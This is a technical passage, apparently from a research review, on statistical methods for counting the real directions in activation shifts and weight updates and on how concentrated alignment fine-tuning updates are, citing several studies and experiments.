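Shuffling across prompts assumes that a coordinate is equally noisy for every prompt. If some prompts give noisier shifts, shuffling spreads their noise evenly and lowers the bulk edge, so noise can be mistaken for a real direction. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (Hong, Sheng and Dobriban, 2020) gives an example with one real direction and uneven noise, where shuffling selected eleven directions.

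Their alternative flips the sign of each entry with probability one half. Every entry keeps its size and place, so uneven noise stays uneven, but the flips destroy the pattern of signs that makes up a real direction. When overcounting is the main worry, Hong and colleagues recommend comparing every singular value with the largest one from each flipped copy. With T copies and a cutoff at quantile q, the chance of finding any direction in pure noise is at most 1 − ⌊qT⌋/(T + 1). If the cutoff is the maximum across copies, this bound is 5% for 19 copies and 1% for 99.

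This guarantee requires independent noise entries with symmetric distributions. It limits the risk of detecting a direction when none are real, but it doesn't limit the error in the count when some are. Unlike shuffling, flipping signs also destroys an average shift, so it can detect one in the uncentred matrix. Shadowing affects both methods.

For weight updates, Gupta suggests either shuffling all the entries of ΔW or flipping their signs. The two can give very different answers. In a square matrix of independent noise where a tenth of the rows have ten times the variance of the rest, the true bulk edge is 18.3 times the variance of the ordinary rows. Sign flips preserve that edge, but shuffling lowers it to 7.6 times, and more than 300 noise directions in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would exceed the lower edge.

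### Fitting the noise level

If the noise is white, a formula can replace the scrambled copies. The analyst first estimates the noise level σ by dividing the observed median singular value by 0.81√n, since the median in an n-by-n noise matrix is about 0.81σ√n. A few strong real directions barely change the median, but they inflate the total energy, which makes it a poor guide to the noise level. The analyst then counts the singular values above the bulk edge of 2σ√n, or about 2.48 times the median, with a small allowance for Tracy–Widom variation.

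Matrices of other shapes need a different constant. For 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, the median must include only the 200 nonzero singular values. The method also assumes that the middle of the spectrum is noise. If half the directions are real, signal raises the median and the estimated edge is too high.

### The Gavish–Donoho threshold

Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, solve the different problem of choosing which directions to keep so that the truncated matrix is as close as possible to the real one.

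For a square matrix, with strengths measured in units of σ√n, a real direction of strength x above 1 appears in the data with singular value x + 1/x. Leaving it out gives a squared error of x², while keeping it gives 2 + 3/x², because noise has changed both its strength and its direction. The two errors are equal at x = √3, where the observed singular value is √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3. The rule is therefore to keep singular values above (4/√3)σ√n, or about 2.309σ√n. If σ is unknown, it can be estimated from the median singular value, which makes the threshold 2.858 times that median.

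A direction can be clearly real and still not worth keeping. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the bulk edge is 128σ and the Gavish–Donoho threshold is 148σ. Under white noise, a singular value of 135σ would be overwhelming evidence of a real direction, since chance variation at the edge is well below 1σ. Yet keeping that direction would produce almost twice as much error as leaving it out.

The gap is wider for activation shifts. With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, a spike needs a strength of 4.5 to stand out from noise but about 24 to pass the Gavish–Donoho threshold. A spike of strength 10 easily passes a significance test, but including it in the reconstruction would give 2.8 times the squared error of leaving it out. The number of singular values above the Gavish–Donoho threshold is the number of directions worth reconstructing, which tends to be lower than the number detected.

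The derivation assumes white noise and a rank that is small relative to the matrix. In Gavish and Donoho's simulations, the predicted error was already inaccurate for rank 4 in a 50-by-50 matrix.

### Sequential tests and cross-validation

A test of the second direction must account for the decision to accept the first, because that decision was based on the same data. *Selecting the number of principal components* (2014) derives tests that do this. In simulations with a 20-by-10 matrix of true rank 1, the p-values were small for the first direction and roughly uniform for the second, as they should be. *Principal component analysis in econometrics* (2025) also builds the earlier rejections into its test statistic. The 2014 paper points out that a full-rank signal looks the same as a low-rank signal with more noise, an ambiguity no test can remove.

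Cross-validation chooses the rank that best predicts hidden entries. In bi-cross-validation, which Hong and colleagues list among the alternatives, the analyst divides the matrix into four blocks:

| | |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| C | D |

The analyst hides block A and predicts it as B·D_k⁺·C, where D_k⁺ is the inverse of D restricted to its k strongest directions. This prediction is exact when there is no noise and both the full matrix and D have rank k. The method works on a single weight update, but it assumes that the noise in A is independent of the noise in the other blocks. Like the Gavish–Donoho threshold, it tends to keep directions that improve a prediction and may omit weaker real ones.

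### Splitting the prompts

Replication needs fewer assumptions about the noise. For activation shifts, the analyst divides the prompts at random into two halves, finds the k strongest directions in each and computes the subspace overlap,

overlap = ‖U_AᵀU_B‖² / k

where the columns of U_A and U_B are the two sets of directions and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages k/d for random ones in d dimensions.

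Even when a direction is real, estimates of it from two halves of the prompts can have an overlap close to zero. Take the spike of strength 10 and split the 200 prompts into two groups of 100. Each group's estimate has a squared cosine of 0.12 with the true direction, so the overlap between the two estimates is roughly the square of this, about 0.013. That is more than fifty times the chance level of 1/4,096. With 20,000 prompts, the overlap rises to 0.92. A low overlap may therefore mean that there are too few prompts, and overlap should always be compared with the chance level.

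A more direct check is to estimate a direction from one half and measure the variance along it in the other. In the same example, the variance along the estimated direction is 56 times the noise variance in the half used to estimate it, but 2.2 times in the other half. Pure noise would give 55 and 1, so a real direction is far easier to tell from noise in the held-out half.

Related prompts should stay in the same half, or near-copies will inflate the overlap. Even then, a coordinate that is noisy for every prompt will replicate perfectly. Replication shows that a direction is stable, but connecting it to alignment still requires a matched control.

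### Changing the number of prompts

Many rank measures rise with the number of prompts even when the data contain no real directions. For pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, the participation ratio is 98 with 100 prompts, 191 with 200, 1,344 with 2,000 and 3,400 with 20,000. An analyst can check for this by repeating the measurement on random subsets of different sizes. If the measure is still rising at the largest size, it mainly reflects the number of prompts. The count of directions above the noise edge can also rise, but this is because more prompts make weaker real directions detectable.

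The subsets should contain no repeated prompts. The usual bootstrap draws n prompts from n with replacement, so a sample of 200 contains about 127 different prompts on average, and its rank cannot exceed the number of different prompts. Repeated prompts also concentrate the energy in fewer directions. For pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, the bootstrap lowers the participation ratio from 191 to about 98, so an interval built from bootstrap samples may lie entirely below the original estimate.

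Altaf's bootstrap instead resamples whole layers and averages rank measures that are already computed. This avoids the bias, but the interval describes only the variation between layers in one training run.

### What counts as noise in one weight update?

Someone studying activation shifts can collect 200 more prompts and treat whatever changes between the two sets as noise. A single weight update has no second sample to compare it with. The random-matrix formulas treat its rows as samples, but each row belongs to a different output unit, and training adjusts all the rows together. Gupta lists this as one of the approach's unresolved problems.

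"Noise" in an update means the part that could have been different if training had used other batches, another random seed or another sample of the same kind of data. Rounding the stored weights also adds error. These sources of noise can differ in size and direction.

The noise from choosing a batch can be measured during training. Chaitanya, Zhou and Gionis (2026), in *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?*, split each batch into two halves and compute a gradient from each, G₁ and G₂. The full-batch gradient is (G₁ + G₂)/2, and (G₁ − G₂)/2 has mean zero and the same covariance as the noise in the full-batch gradient. They calculate the average variance per entry of this noise, follow it through the optimiser's running average of gradients, and obtain a bulk edge.

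In a 70-million-parameter model, 94% to 97% of the directions in this running average were below the edge. But together, these directions pointed the same way as an independently sampled gradient in every matrix examined. Chaitanya and colleagues also warn that the edge is approximate because real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than others. The method needs access to the training run, and the noise in a single step doesn't determine the noise in the sum of thousands of steps.

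The same subtraction works for complete runs. If two runs differ only in seed and data sample, half the difference between their updates estimates the noise in their average, including any correlations between weights. But if the updates were pure noise, the average would still have a larger top singular value than the half-difference about half the time, so a convincing test needs more than two runs. A direction that appears under only one seed counts as noise here, but it still affects that model's behavior.

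Each baseline therefore settles a different question.

| Baseline | Question it can settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian matrix | Is the update more concentrated than independent, equally noisy entries? | Whether that is unusual for trained weights |
| Difference of two random initialisations | The same, using the model's own starting distribution | The same |
| Second seed | Which directions return when training is repeated? | Whether alignment content causes them |
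| Two unrelated checkpoints | Would any two trained models give a similar spectrum? | What this particular training did |
| Matched control | Does the result depend on the alignment content? | Effects of anything left unmatched |

The Gaussian and initialisation baselines are nearly interchangeable. On one small model, Altaf found that their average stable ranks were 0.434 and 0.436 of the maximum. The difference between two models can fall well below such baselines even when neither was fine-tuned from the other. Altaf found that the published SFT checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B did not descend from the main release of the base model, although the names suggest it did. The difference between these unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, against 0.080 for the real SFT update and 0.336 for noise. No rank measure would have revealed the mistake, but the cosine between the two sets of weights was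 0.00, compared with 0.995 for the checkpoint and its true parent.

A claim about alignment needs a matched control, and matching is rarely complete. Altaf used the same number of training tokens for instruction data and computer code. Because code files are long, the code run took about 700 optimiser steps and the instruction run about 1,850. An extra code run matched the number of steps instead, which required more than twice as many code tokens.

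### When the noise is not white

With 200 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, any activation coordinate with more than about 5.5 times the typical variance will produce a spike, even if it is unrelated to the others. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes these spikes. Comparing the data with copies shuffled within each coordinate also works, because the copies contain the same spikes. However, alignment training might act through these high-variance coordinates, so rescaling changes what the count means, and it is worth reporting the count with and without rescaling.

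Heavy tails cause two problems. A few extreme entries can each create a strong direction, which sign flips account for because they leave the entries in place. A heavy-tailed spectrum is more serious, because if the singular values decline gradually with no clear bulk, there is no edge above which to count directions. Gupta recommends working with ΔW rather than W, because the spectrum of W is often heavy-tailed, and comparing the fitted curve with the actual spectrum. If the two don't match, it is better to report the whole spectrum than a number of real directions.

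Correlated samples can produce the largest errors. Suppose an analyst takes ten tokens from each of 200 prompts, and the ten shifts within each prompt are almost identical. The noise eigenvalues are still those of 200 samples, at least 12.4 times the noise variance. The formula for 2,000 samples puts the edge at 5.9 times the noise variance, so the analyst would count all 200 nonzero eigenvalues as real. Using one token per prompt, or the average over each prompt, avoids this. Hong and colleagues also adapt sign flipping to noise that is dependent within blocks.

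The effect of correlations between coordinates is harder to remove. Shuffling and sign flips both destroy these correlations in the baseline, so their effect in the real data is counted as signal. One remedy is to use the activation shifts of a matched control on the same prompts as the baseline, which keeps the correlations that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

### Thresholds on trained networks

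Researchers have tested noise thresholds mostly on complete weight matrices, not on updates. In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices based on Random Matrix Theory*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) compared two ways of fitting the noise level in small image classifiers. For one layer with 1,024 directions, the two methods gave counts of 51 and 47 real directions after training on handwritten digits, and 226 and 260 after training on colour photographs, where the noise curve fitted less well. The choice of method made little difference to performance. In another network, removing the directions below either threshold from every layer gave 76.3% accuracy on the photographs. These are favourable cases, because Nishikawa and colleagues chose types of network for which earlier tests had rejected heavy tails.

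The fit can vary greatly even within one model. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, report a fitting error of 0.01 for one matrix of an image transformer and 0.74 for another. When they removed half the weights and briefly retrained the model, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 82.6% with a method based directly on the noise edge, and to 81.7% when they removed the smallest weights. It fell to 83.3% when they used the edge only to guide how much to remove from each layer and then restored useful weights. They conclude that removing everything below the edge is too crude.

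An error in the estimated noise level can account for most of the directions counted. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, 1,519 of 4,096 directions lie above the noise edge in one type of attention matrix in LLaMA-2-7B, and 1,392 in another. For a square matrix, the paper estimates the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 2, but the Marchenko–Pastur law requires dividing by about 0.65 on the same scale, so the estimate is about a third of the true value. With that estimate and the usual edge formula, nearly 1,300 directions of a pure noise matrix of this size would also lie above the edge, and they would hold about 72% of its energy. The reported counts are therefore poor evidence of how many directions are real.

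Their removal experiments still show that directions below a noise edge can also matter to a model. Removing every direction above the edge from Mistral-7B's attention matrices lowered its score on a sentence-completion test from 81% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Removing an equal number of weaker directions from LLaMA-2-7B did less damage, but its score on a broad knowledge test still fell from 46% to 33%, where guessing gives 25%.

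### A procedure for activation shifts

1. Take one activation per prompt, at the same position and with the same chat format for both models.
2. Keep the matrix uncentred to look for a consistent shift, and centre it to study variation between prompts.
3. Look for coordinates with very large variance, and run the analysis with and without rescaling them.
4. Make at least 19 sign-flipped copies and count the singular values above the largest one from any copy. Subtract very strong directions and repeat.
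5. Find the directions in half of the prompts and measure their variance in the other half.
6. Repeat with smaller subsets, without replacement, and with a matched control on the same prompts.

### A procedure for a weight update

1. Check that the fine-tuned model descends from the base model, using the cosine between their weights, and that rounding has not erased much of the update.
2. Estimate the noise level from the median singular value and compare the whole spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur curve. If the fit is poor, don't report a count from the formula.
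3. Count the singular values above the largest one from sign-flipped copies, and describe them as departures from independent entries.
4. Report each rank measure next to its value for a Gaussian matrix of the same shape.
5. If training is possible, repeat it with a new seed and data sample to find the stable directions, and train a matched control before attributing any of them to alignment.

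## How concentrated are the weight changes that alignment training makes?

A typical fine-tuning update has a few very strong directions and a long tail of weak ones, so how concentrated it appears depends on how heavily a measure counts each. Published descriptions of these updates therefore differ more in their wording than in their measurements. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, call the updates from RL approximately low-rank. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, conclude that full fine-tuning produces updates far from low-rank. Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, report ranks between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum.

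Biderman and colleagues measured the 90% energy rank of the update at eight points while training Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code. At the earliest point, after 0.25 billion tokens, the rank was already 10 to 100 times the ranks people usually choose for LoRA, and it rose with further training. In one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, about 2,000 directions held 90% of the energy. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the figure for pure noise of that size would be about 2,090, so this measure barely distinguishes the update from noise.

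Biderman and colleagues measured spectra only for continued pretraining on code, and they caution that instruction tuning might give lower ranks. They also note that a high-rank update doesn't rule out a low-rank one that works equally well. Their LoRA results suggest this is true for chat data, where even low ranks matched full fine-tuning. For code, ranks of 16 to 64 tended to be too small.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured updates from two RL methods and two preference methods, and found that one DPO update had 99.8% of full rank. They don't state the cutoff below which they count a singular value as zero. Altaf points out that floating-point precision sets the usual default. With a cutoff that low, a matrix of random noise also has about 100% of full rank, so the result rules out little beyond an exactly low-rank update.

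### The same update by five measures

Altaf fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text: 10,000 instruction examples, Wikipedia articles, Python code, and Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. For each model, all runs used the same optimiser settings and about the same number of tokens, just under 2 million per pass for three passes. The table gives averages over the 168 attention and MLP matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Attention matrices move information between tokens, and MLP matrices process each token separately. The first five rows are percentages of the maximum rank, and the last is a share of energy. Noise here is the difference between two random initialisations of the model.

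| Measure | Instruction SFT | DPO | Shuffled words | Pretrained weights | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count, cutoff 1% | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Entropy effective rank | 81.6 | 81.0 | 74.5 | 84.6 | 92.8 |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1 | 53.6 | 44.0 | 59.0 | 71.6 |
| Participation ratio | 38.1 | 29.5 | 20.2 | 53.7 | 75.4 |
| Stable rank | 9.7 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Energy in the top direction | 4.2 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

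The SFT update's threshold count is about 2% lower than that of noise, while its stable rank is lower by a factor of 4.5. The gap in stable rank is larger on SmolLM2, where the update is at 2.5% of the maximum and noise is at 35.4%.

With the strongest direction removed from each, the Qwen SFT update has a stable rank of 12.6% of the maximum, compared with 44.0% for noise, so a single outlying direction doesn't explain the result. The updates are also more concentrated than the pretrained weights, by about half on Qwen and by 75–86% on SmolLM2, although the SFT update and the weights are equally concentrated in one type of Qwen matrix.

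"Low-rank" is still a poor description of these updates. The top direction is seven times as prominent as it would be in noise, but it holds only 4.2% of the energy, and capturing 90% of the energy takes more than half of the available directions.

### Instruction data, Wikipedia and scrambled text

These results are specific to alignment only if training on other data gives different ones. On Qwen, the stable rank was 9.7% of the maximum for instructions, compared with 9.3% and 9.4% for the Wikipedia and code controls. Repeating each run with a new seed and data sample changed these figures by at most 0.14 percentage points. The type of data mattered more on SmolLM2, but instructions, at 2.5%, fell between Wikipedia at 2.0% and code at 3.4%. A second seed changed these figures by at most 0.03 points.

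The extra code runs matched the instruction runs in optimiser steps instead of tokens. Their stable rank rose to 11.4% on Qwen and 4.2% on SmolLM2, further from that of the instruction update. Concentration therefore depends on the amount of training as well as its content. The comparison still has another mismatch, because the instruction runs learned only from answer tokens, while the control runs learned from every token.

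The data had a clearer effect on the directions themselves. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of each pair of updates.

| Subspace overlap | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia, two seeds | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Instructions and Wikipedia | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Instructions and code | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Instructions and random directions | 0.04 | 0.02 |

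Two updates with nearly identical spectra can therefore point in quite different directions. But updates from unrelated datasets overlap four to six times more than chance, so some directions recur regardless of the text.

For preference training, Altaf started from the Qwen SFT model and ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers. A matched control used the same pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped in a random half, leaving no net preference to learn. On about 190 held-out pairs, the DPO model favoured the chosen answer 65% of the time and the control 51%. The two updates were the same size, and their stable ranks were 5.3% and 5.5% of the maximum. The DPO update had an overlap of 0.27 with the control update and 0.28 with the update from a second DPO run.

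Altaf concludes that almost none of the update's shape or direction came from learning the preferences. The evidence on shape is strong for this run, but the evidence on direction is weaker because the control used the same prompts and answers as the first DPO run, while the second DPO run used a fresh sample. If shared text raises the overlap, it inflated the control's overlap, and the preferences may account for part of the 0.28. The training was also light. Its average loss was 0.69 (ln 2), the value DPO starts from before the model has learned anything, although a second run reached 74% on held-out pairs.

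Training on shuffled words gave the most concentrated updates, with a single direction holding 9% of the energy on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. A model can learn little from scrambled text beyond how common each word is, so Altaf checked whether the top direction pushes the model towards frequent tokens. It did in the last third of Qwen's layers, with an average correlation of 0.33, but the instruction and code updates showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.19. The high concentration remains unexplained, but it shows that a highly concentrated update need not contain any useful skill or safety rule.

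These controls cover models of half a billion parameters or fewer, with at most two seeds per condition and only one model for DPO. They use one dataset for general instruction following and one for preferences, neither of which was built to teach refusal. Refusal training in a large model could leave a more distinctive spectrum, but showing that would require the same kind of control.

### Released models and rounding error

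Altaf also measured thirteen released pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Threshold counts ranged from 91% to 99% of full rank, while stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than for noise. In Qwen3-8B, an average of 243 directions per matrix were stronger than any direction in a noise matrix of the same size and energy.

Developers had trained three of the thirteen models on mathematics or code rather than for general assistance. The updates to these three were also concentrated, one more than the update for the instruct version of the same base model and two less. Being more concentrated than noise is a weak test, since the two unrelated OLMo checkpoints described earlier also passed it easily.

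Rounding can also hide small weight changes. Developers usually release weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant bits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than about 0.00006 rounds back to the old value. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, give a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, which is roughly how far one step moves a weight. A weight near 0.02 therefore needs about 20 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

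If the training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, small steps accumulate until they cross the gap. Otherwise they disappear. Altaf's first runs stored the weights only in bf16, and 77–98% of the weights never changed. Altaf discarded those runs and kept full-precision weights for the results above.

Rounding can also raise the measured rank. A rank-1 change stored in bf16 becomes a rank-1 matrix plus small, scattered rounding errors, and the sum is normally full-rank. For each released pair stored in bf16, Altaf simulated the rounding error and counted the directions of the update that were stronger than any direction in that error. For most pairs, at least 91% of the update's directions were stronger, compared with 13% for the DPO stage of OLMo 2 and 3% for its RL stage. In the DPO and RL updates, 39% and 52% of the entries, respectively, were exactly zero.

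The threshold counts of the two OLMo stages, 91% and 92% of full rank, may therefore come largely from rounding error. Rounding error may also account for part of the near-full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues report, since their models were also in bf16. The OLMo stages have the lowest stable ranks of the thirteen, 1.2% and 1.3% of the maximum, but Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from them because each stage changed the weights by less than half a percent.

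### Is an unchanged effective rank evidence of superficiality?

Other work measures the weights W before and after training instead of the update. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, compared the entropy effective rank of weight matrices in base and instruct models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The values hardly differed. One matrix in Qwen3-14B, for example, had an effective rank of 935 in both versions. They take this as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

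Altaf reproduced the measurement on two of the same pairs, where post-training changed the effective rank by 0.13% and 0.06%. The measurement had lacked a comparison with a random update of the same size as the post-training update. Adding such a random update changed the effective rank by at most 0.5% across seven base and instruct pairs.

The random update did, however, ruin the model. Altaf tested Qwen3-0.6B on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

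| Model | Change in effective rank of W | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 59.5% |
| Base + Gaussian update (two draws) | 0.50% | 4.1%, 4.8% |
| Base + real singular values, random directions | 0.48% | 5.8% |
| Instruct (base + real update) | 0.13% | 64.5% |

The update in the third row has exactly the same singular values as the real one, so every rank measure of ΔW is identical, yet accuracy falls by more than 50 percentage points. An update's effect on a model depends on its directions, which rank measures don't capture.

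The base and instruct models answered in different prompt formats, so the 5-point difference between them is not a clean measure of the real update's effect. Many answers from the damaged models also ran past the length limit. Even among finished answers, a random update cut the base model's accuracy from 63% to 7–8%. The test covers only one model and one task, but it is enough to show that effective rank can stay nearly constant when an update severely damages a model.

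The real update changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than a random one did, so it is not random with respect to the weights. This doesn't show whether the update is superficial. Wu and colleagues also infer that post-training largely preserves the singular subspaces of the weights. The effective rank cannot support this inference, because it depends only on the singular values. An arbitrary rotation of a matrix's outputs changes all its output directions but leaves its effective rank the same.

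The singular values of W are insensitive to post-training because adding an update ΔW can move each of them by at most the largest singular value of ΔW, and post-training updates are small. In the seven pairs, the overall size of the updates was 1–13% of that of the weights. *GRRR* (2026) finds the same stability across dozens of SFT and RL stages, even where the resulting models behave differently. In one SFT stage, the update had a stable rank of 382, but only 1.3% of that carried over into the stable rank of the weights.

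The same arithmetic helps to explain the intruder dimensions that *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found only in LoRA models. Suppose an update is 8% of the size of W, and the strongest direction of W holds 2.2% of its energy, as in Qwen2.5-0.5B. If the update's top direction holds 4.2% of the update's energy, it is only about a ninth as strong as the top direction of W, too weak to stand out among the existing directions. A rank-1 LoRA update of the same size puts all its energy into one direction, which is more than half as strong as the top direction of W and ranks near the top of the new matrix. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* attributes most of LoRA's forgetting of earlier abilities to these new directions. Learning rate and scaling factor matter as well as adapter rank, since LoRA runs with nearly the same task accuracy can generalise very differently when those settings differ.

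### Why a few directions become strong

Part of the answer may lie in the gradient, to which each token adds one rank-1 term:

G = Σ δ_t x_tᵀ

where x_t is the activation at token t and δ_t is the error signal. Now write each activation as the average activation μ plus a deviation d_t:

G = (Σ δ_t) μᵀ + Σ δ_t d_tᵀ

The first part has rank 1 however many tokens there are. If the errors have a consistent average, it grows in proportion to the number of tokens. If the deviations and errors are unrelated, the second part grows only with the square root of that number. Over 10,000 tokens, the first part then grows 10,000-fold and the second 100-fold. Any other pattern that many tokens share will build up as the first part does, which gives a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones.

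The optimiser then reshapes this sum. Adam, the usual choice, divides each weight's average gradient by its typical size, so in steady training every weight moves by a similar amount and mainly the sign of the gradient matters. Taking signs can add directions. The matrix

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −½ | −½ |
| −½ | 1 | −½ |
| −½ | −½ | 1 |

has rank 2, because its rows sum to zero. Replacing each entry with its sign gives a matrix of rank 3, with singular values 2, 2 and 1. In a large matrix this could turn a low-rank gradient into a full-rank step with most of the energy still at the top.

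Nobody has shown that the gradient mechanism accounts for the spectra in fine-tuned language models, and Altaf mentions it without testing it. Balzano and colleagues prove the stronger result that, in networks with no nonlinear steps, each weight matrix moves only within a fixed small subspace throughout training if the target is low-rank. They say the theory is almost entirely limited to such networks. Their examples with nonlinear steps are image classifiers, where most of the change is in a small share of the singular values.

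### Updates from reinforcement learning

Cai and colleagues report that RL updates are more concentrated than SFT updates. In their comparison, SFT updates were 10 to 100 times larger, and the top direction held a smaller share of them. However, their SFT and RL runs on Qwen3-8B used different datasets, so the training method was not the only difference. Their better-known result, that the top direction alone recovers most of the gain in reasoning once rescaled, concerns the update's effect on behaviour rather than how its energy is distributed.

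*ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) reports the opposite order for models that handle images and text. SFT gave the most concentrated updates of the methods compared, whether measured by entropy effective rank, the share in the top 1% of directions or the share in the top direction. The paper's shares are fractions of the update's norm, which is the square root of its energy, so they look larger than energy shares. For example, a direction with 4% of the energy has 20% of the norm. Since Altaf's runs show that the data and the number of steps can both change concentration, neither order is likely to be a general property of the training method.

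Studies of RL and preference updates agree better on the overall shape. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) tracks the entropy effective rank during training and finds that the update concentrates in a small set of strong directions but keeps a sizeable tail. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds one very large singular value, a rapid drop, and then a slow, almost linear decline. It treats the linear decline as a sign that systematic effects of training, rather than random noise, produced the tail, but in a large square noise matrix, the weaker half of the singular values also lies within about 3% of a straight line.

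An update's concentration is separate from its direction relative to the existing weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, studied direction, using RL in which a program checks the answers. They found that RL barely changed the singular values of W or rotated its strongest directions, while SFT did both much more. Models trained with DPO and a similar preference method behaved like the RL models. *GRRR*, however, found that SFT also leaves the singular values nearly unchanged. Update size may explain much of the difference, because Zhu and colleagues' bounds allow larger updates to cause more rotation and change the singular values more.

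Zhu and colleagues also report that RL avoids "principal weights", the entries that are largest when only the strongest directions of W are kept. The weights that changed overlapped with these less than expected by chance, and with weights close to zero more than expected. Rounding could produce some of this pattern, since a large weight has to move further before its stored value changes. Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding amplifies the effect but deny that it is the cause. They rotated the weights of selected layers without changing what the model computes, and the usual pattern of changed weights disappeared in those layers. But a rotation also changes which individual weights are large, so this test doesn't separate the two explanations.

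Their training experiments are better evidence. RL learned worst when it could change only the principal half of the weights, but it closely followed ordinary training when it could change the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total.

Rounding is also central to the dispute over why RL leaves so many weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues found 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged after RL or preference training, and attributed this mainly to training on text close to what the model already writes. They counted two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001, so a weight smaller than about 0.002 could move to the next bf16 value and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a stricter test on different models and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL and 0.6% to 19% after SFT.

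Miahi and Belilovsky examined RL training one step at a time in five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. The learning signal therefore reaches nearly every weight, but most updates are too small to change the stored value. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. A high proportion of unchanged weights in a released model is thus weak evidence that RL acted on a small, separate part of the network.

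## Is the long tail of weak directions in an update noise?

Most of an update's energy lies in a long tail of weak directions. If this tail is only noise from training, deleting it would remove nothing the model had learned, and the update would be low-rank for practical purposes, whatever its measured rank.

Abro and Tahir (2026) argue in *Spectral Unforgetting* that the tail is noise. Every training step contains some random error from the choice of batch. Training doesn't correct errors that don't affect the training task, so they accumulate over thousands of steps. They therefore model the update as a low-rank signal plus white noise, and argue that the noise damages abilities the new training data never exercises. For example, a model trained on medical questions might get worse at arithmetic because of random changes that don't affect its loss on medical questions.

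Deleting the tail shows whether the model depends on it, but not whether it arose at random. A random change can harm the model, have no effect, or even become necessary if the rest of the network adapts to it.

### Deleting the tail after narrow fine-tuning

Abro and Tahir's repair method decomposes the update to each weight matrix, estimates the noise level from the median singular value, and drops every direction below the Gavish–Donoho threshold. It then adds what remains to the original weights. The method needs no data or further training.

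They tested the repair on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each fine-tuned separately on seven narrow tasks such as medical exam questions and yes-or-no reading comprehension. Across these 14 settings and nine unrelated benchmarks, fine-tuning lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least 3 points and raised 55 by at least 3 points. In the worst case, training Qwen on the medical questions cut its GSM8K mathematics score from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair restored the GSM8K score to 81.6% and left the medical score at about 75%.

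The closest competitor was interpolation, which averages the weights before and after fine-tuning and so halves every direction of the update.

| Measure (%) | Spectral cut | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Lost performance recovered | 80.9 | 76.3 |
| Unaffected benchmarks still unharmed | 85.4 | 90.2 |
| Incidental gains kept | 73.1 | 55.8 |
| Score on the training task kept | 97.3 | 97.5 |
| Combined score | 83.3 | 76.4 |

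Cutting the tail scores higher than interpolation because it keeps incidental gains. The two methods recovered about the same amount of lost performance, given error margins of 4 to 5 points, and interpolation recovered more of the four largest losses. If the damage were mainly in the tail, deleting the tail should repair clearly more of it than interpolation, which halves the whole update.

Some of the incidental gains probably reflect a learned answer format. After training on Winogrande, a pronoun-resolution task, Qwen's score on an unrelated multiple-choice test rose from 51% to 87%. Interpolation lowered the score to 60%, but cutting the weak directions left it at 85%, so the strongest directions were evidently enough for this gain.

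The advantage also depends on the model. When each setting is scored separately on how well it balances the training task against the other benchmarks, the cut beat interpolation in six of the seven Qwen settings and tied in the other. Of the seven Llama settings, interpolation won four, the cut won one, and two were tied.

### How closely does the tail fit the noise curve?

Abro and Tahir directly checked the fit to the Marchenko–Pastur law on one 8,192-by-3,072 matrix in Llama, where 30 of the 3,072 singular values were above the cut. They scored the fit as 100% minus the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions. The whole update scored 93.1% and the discarded part scored 94.0%. They take this as confirmation that the discarded part contains no signal.

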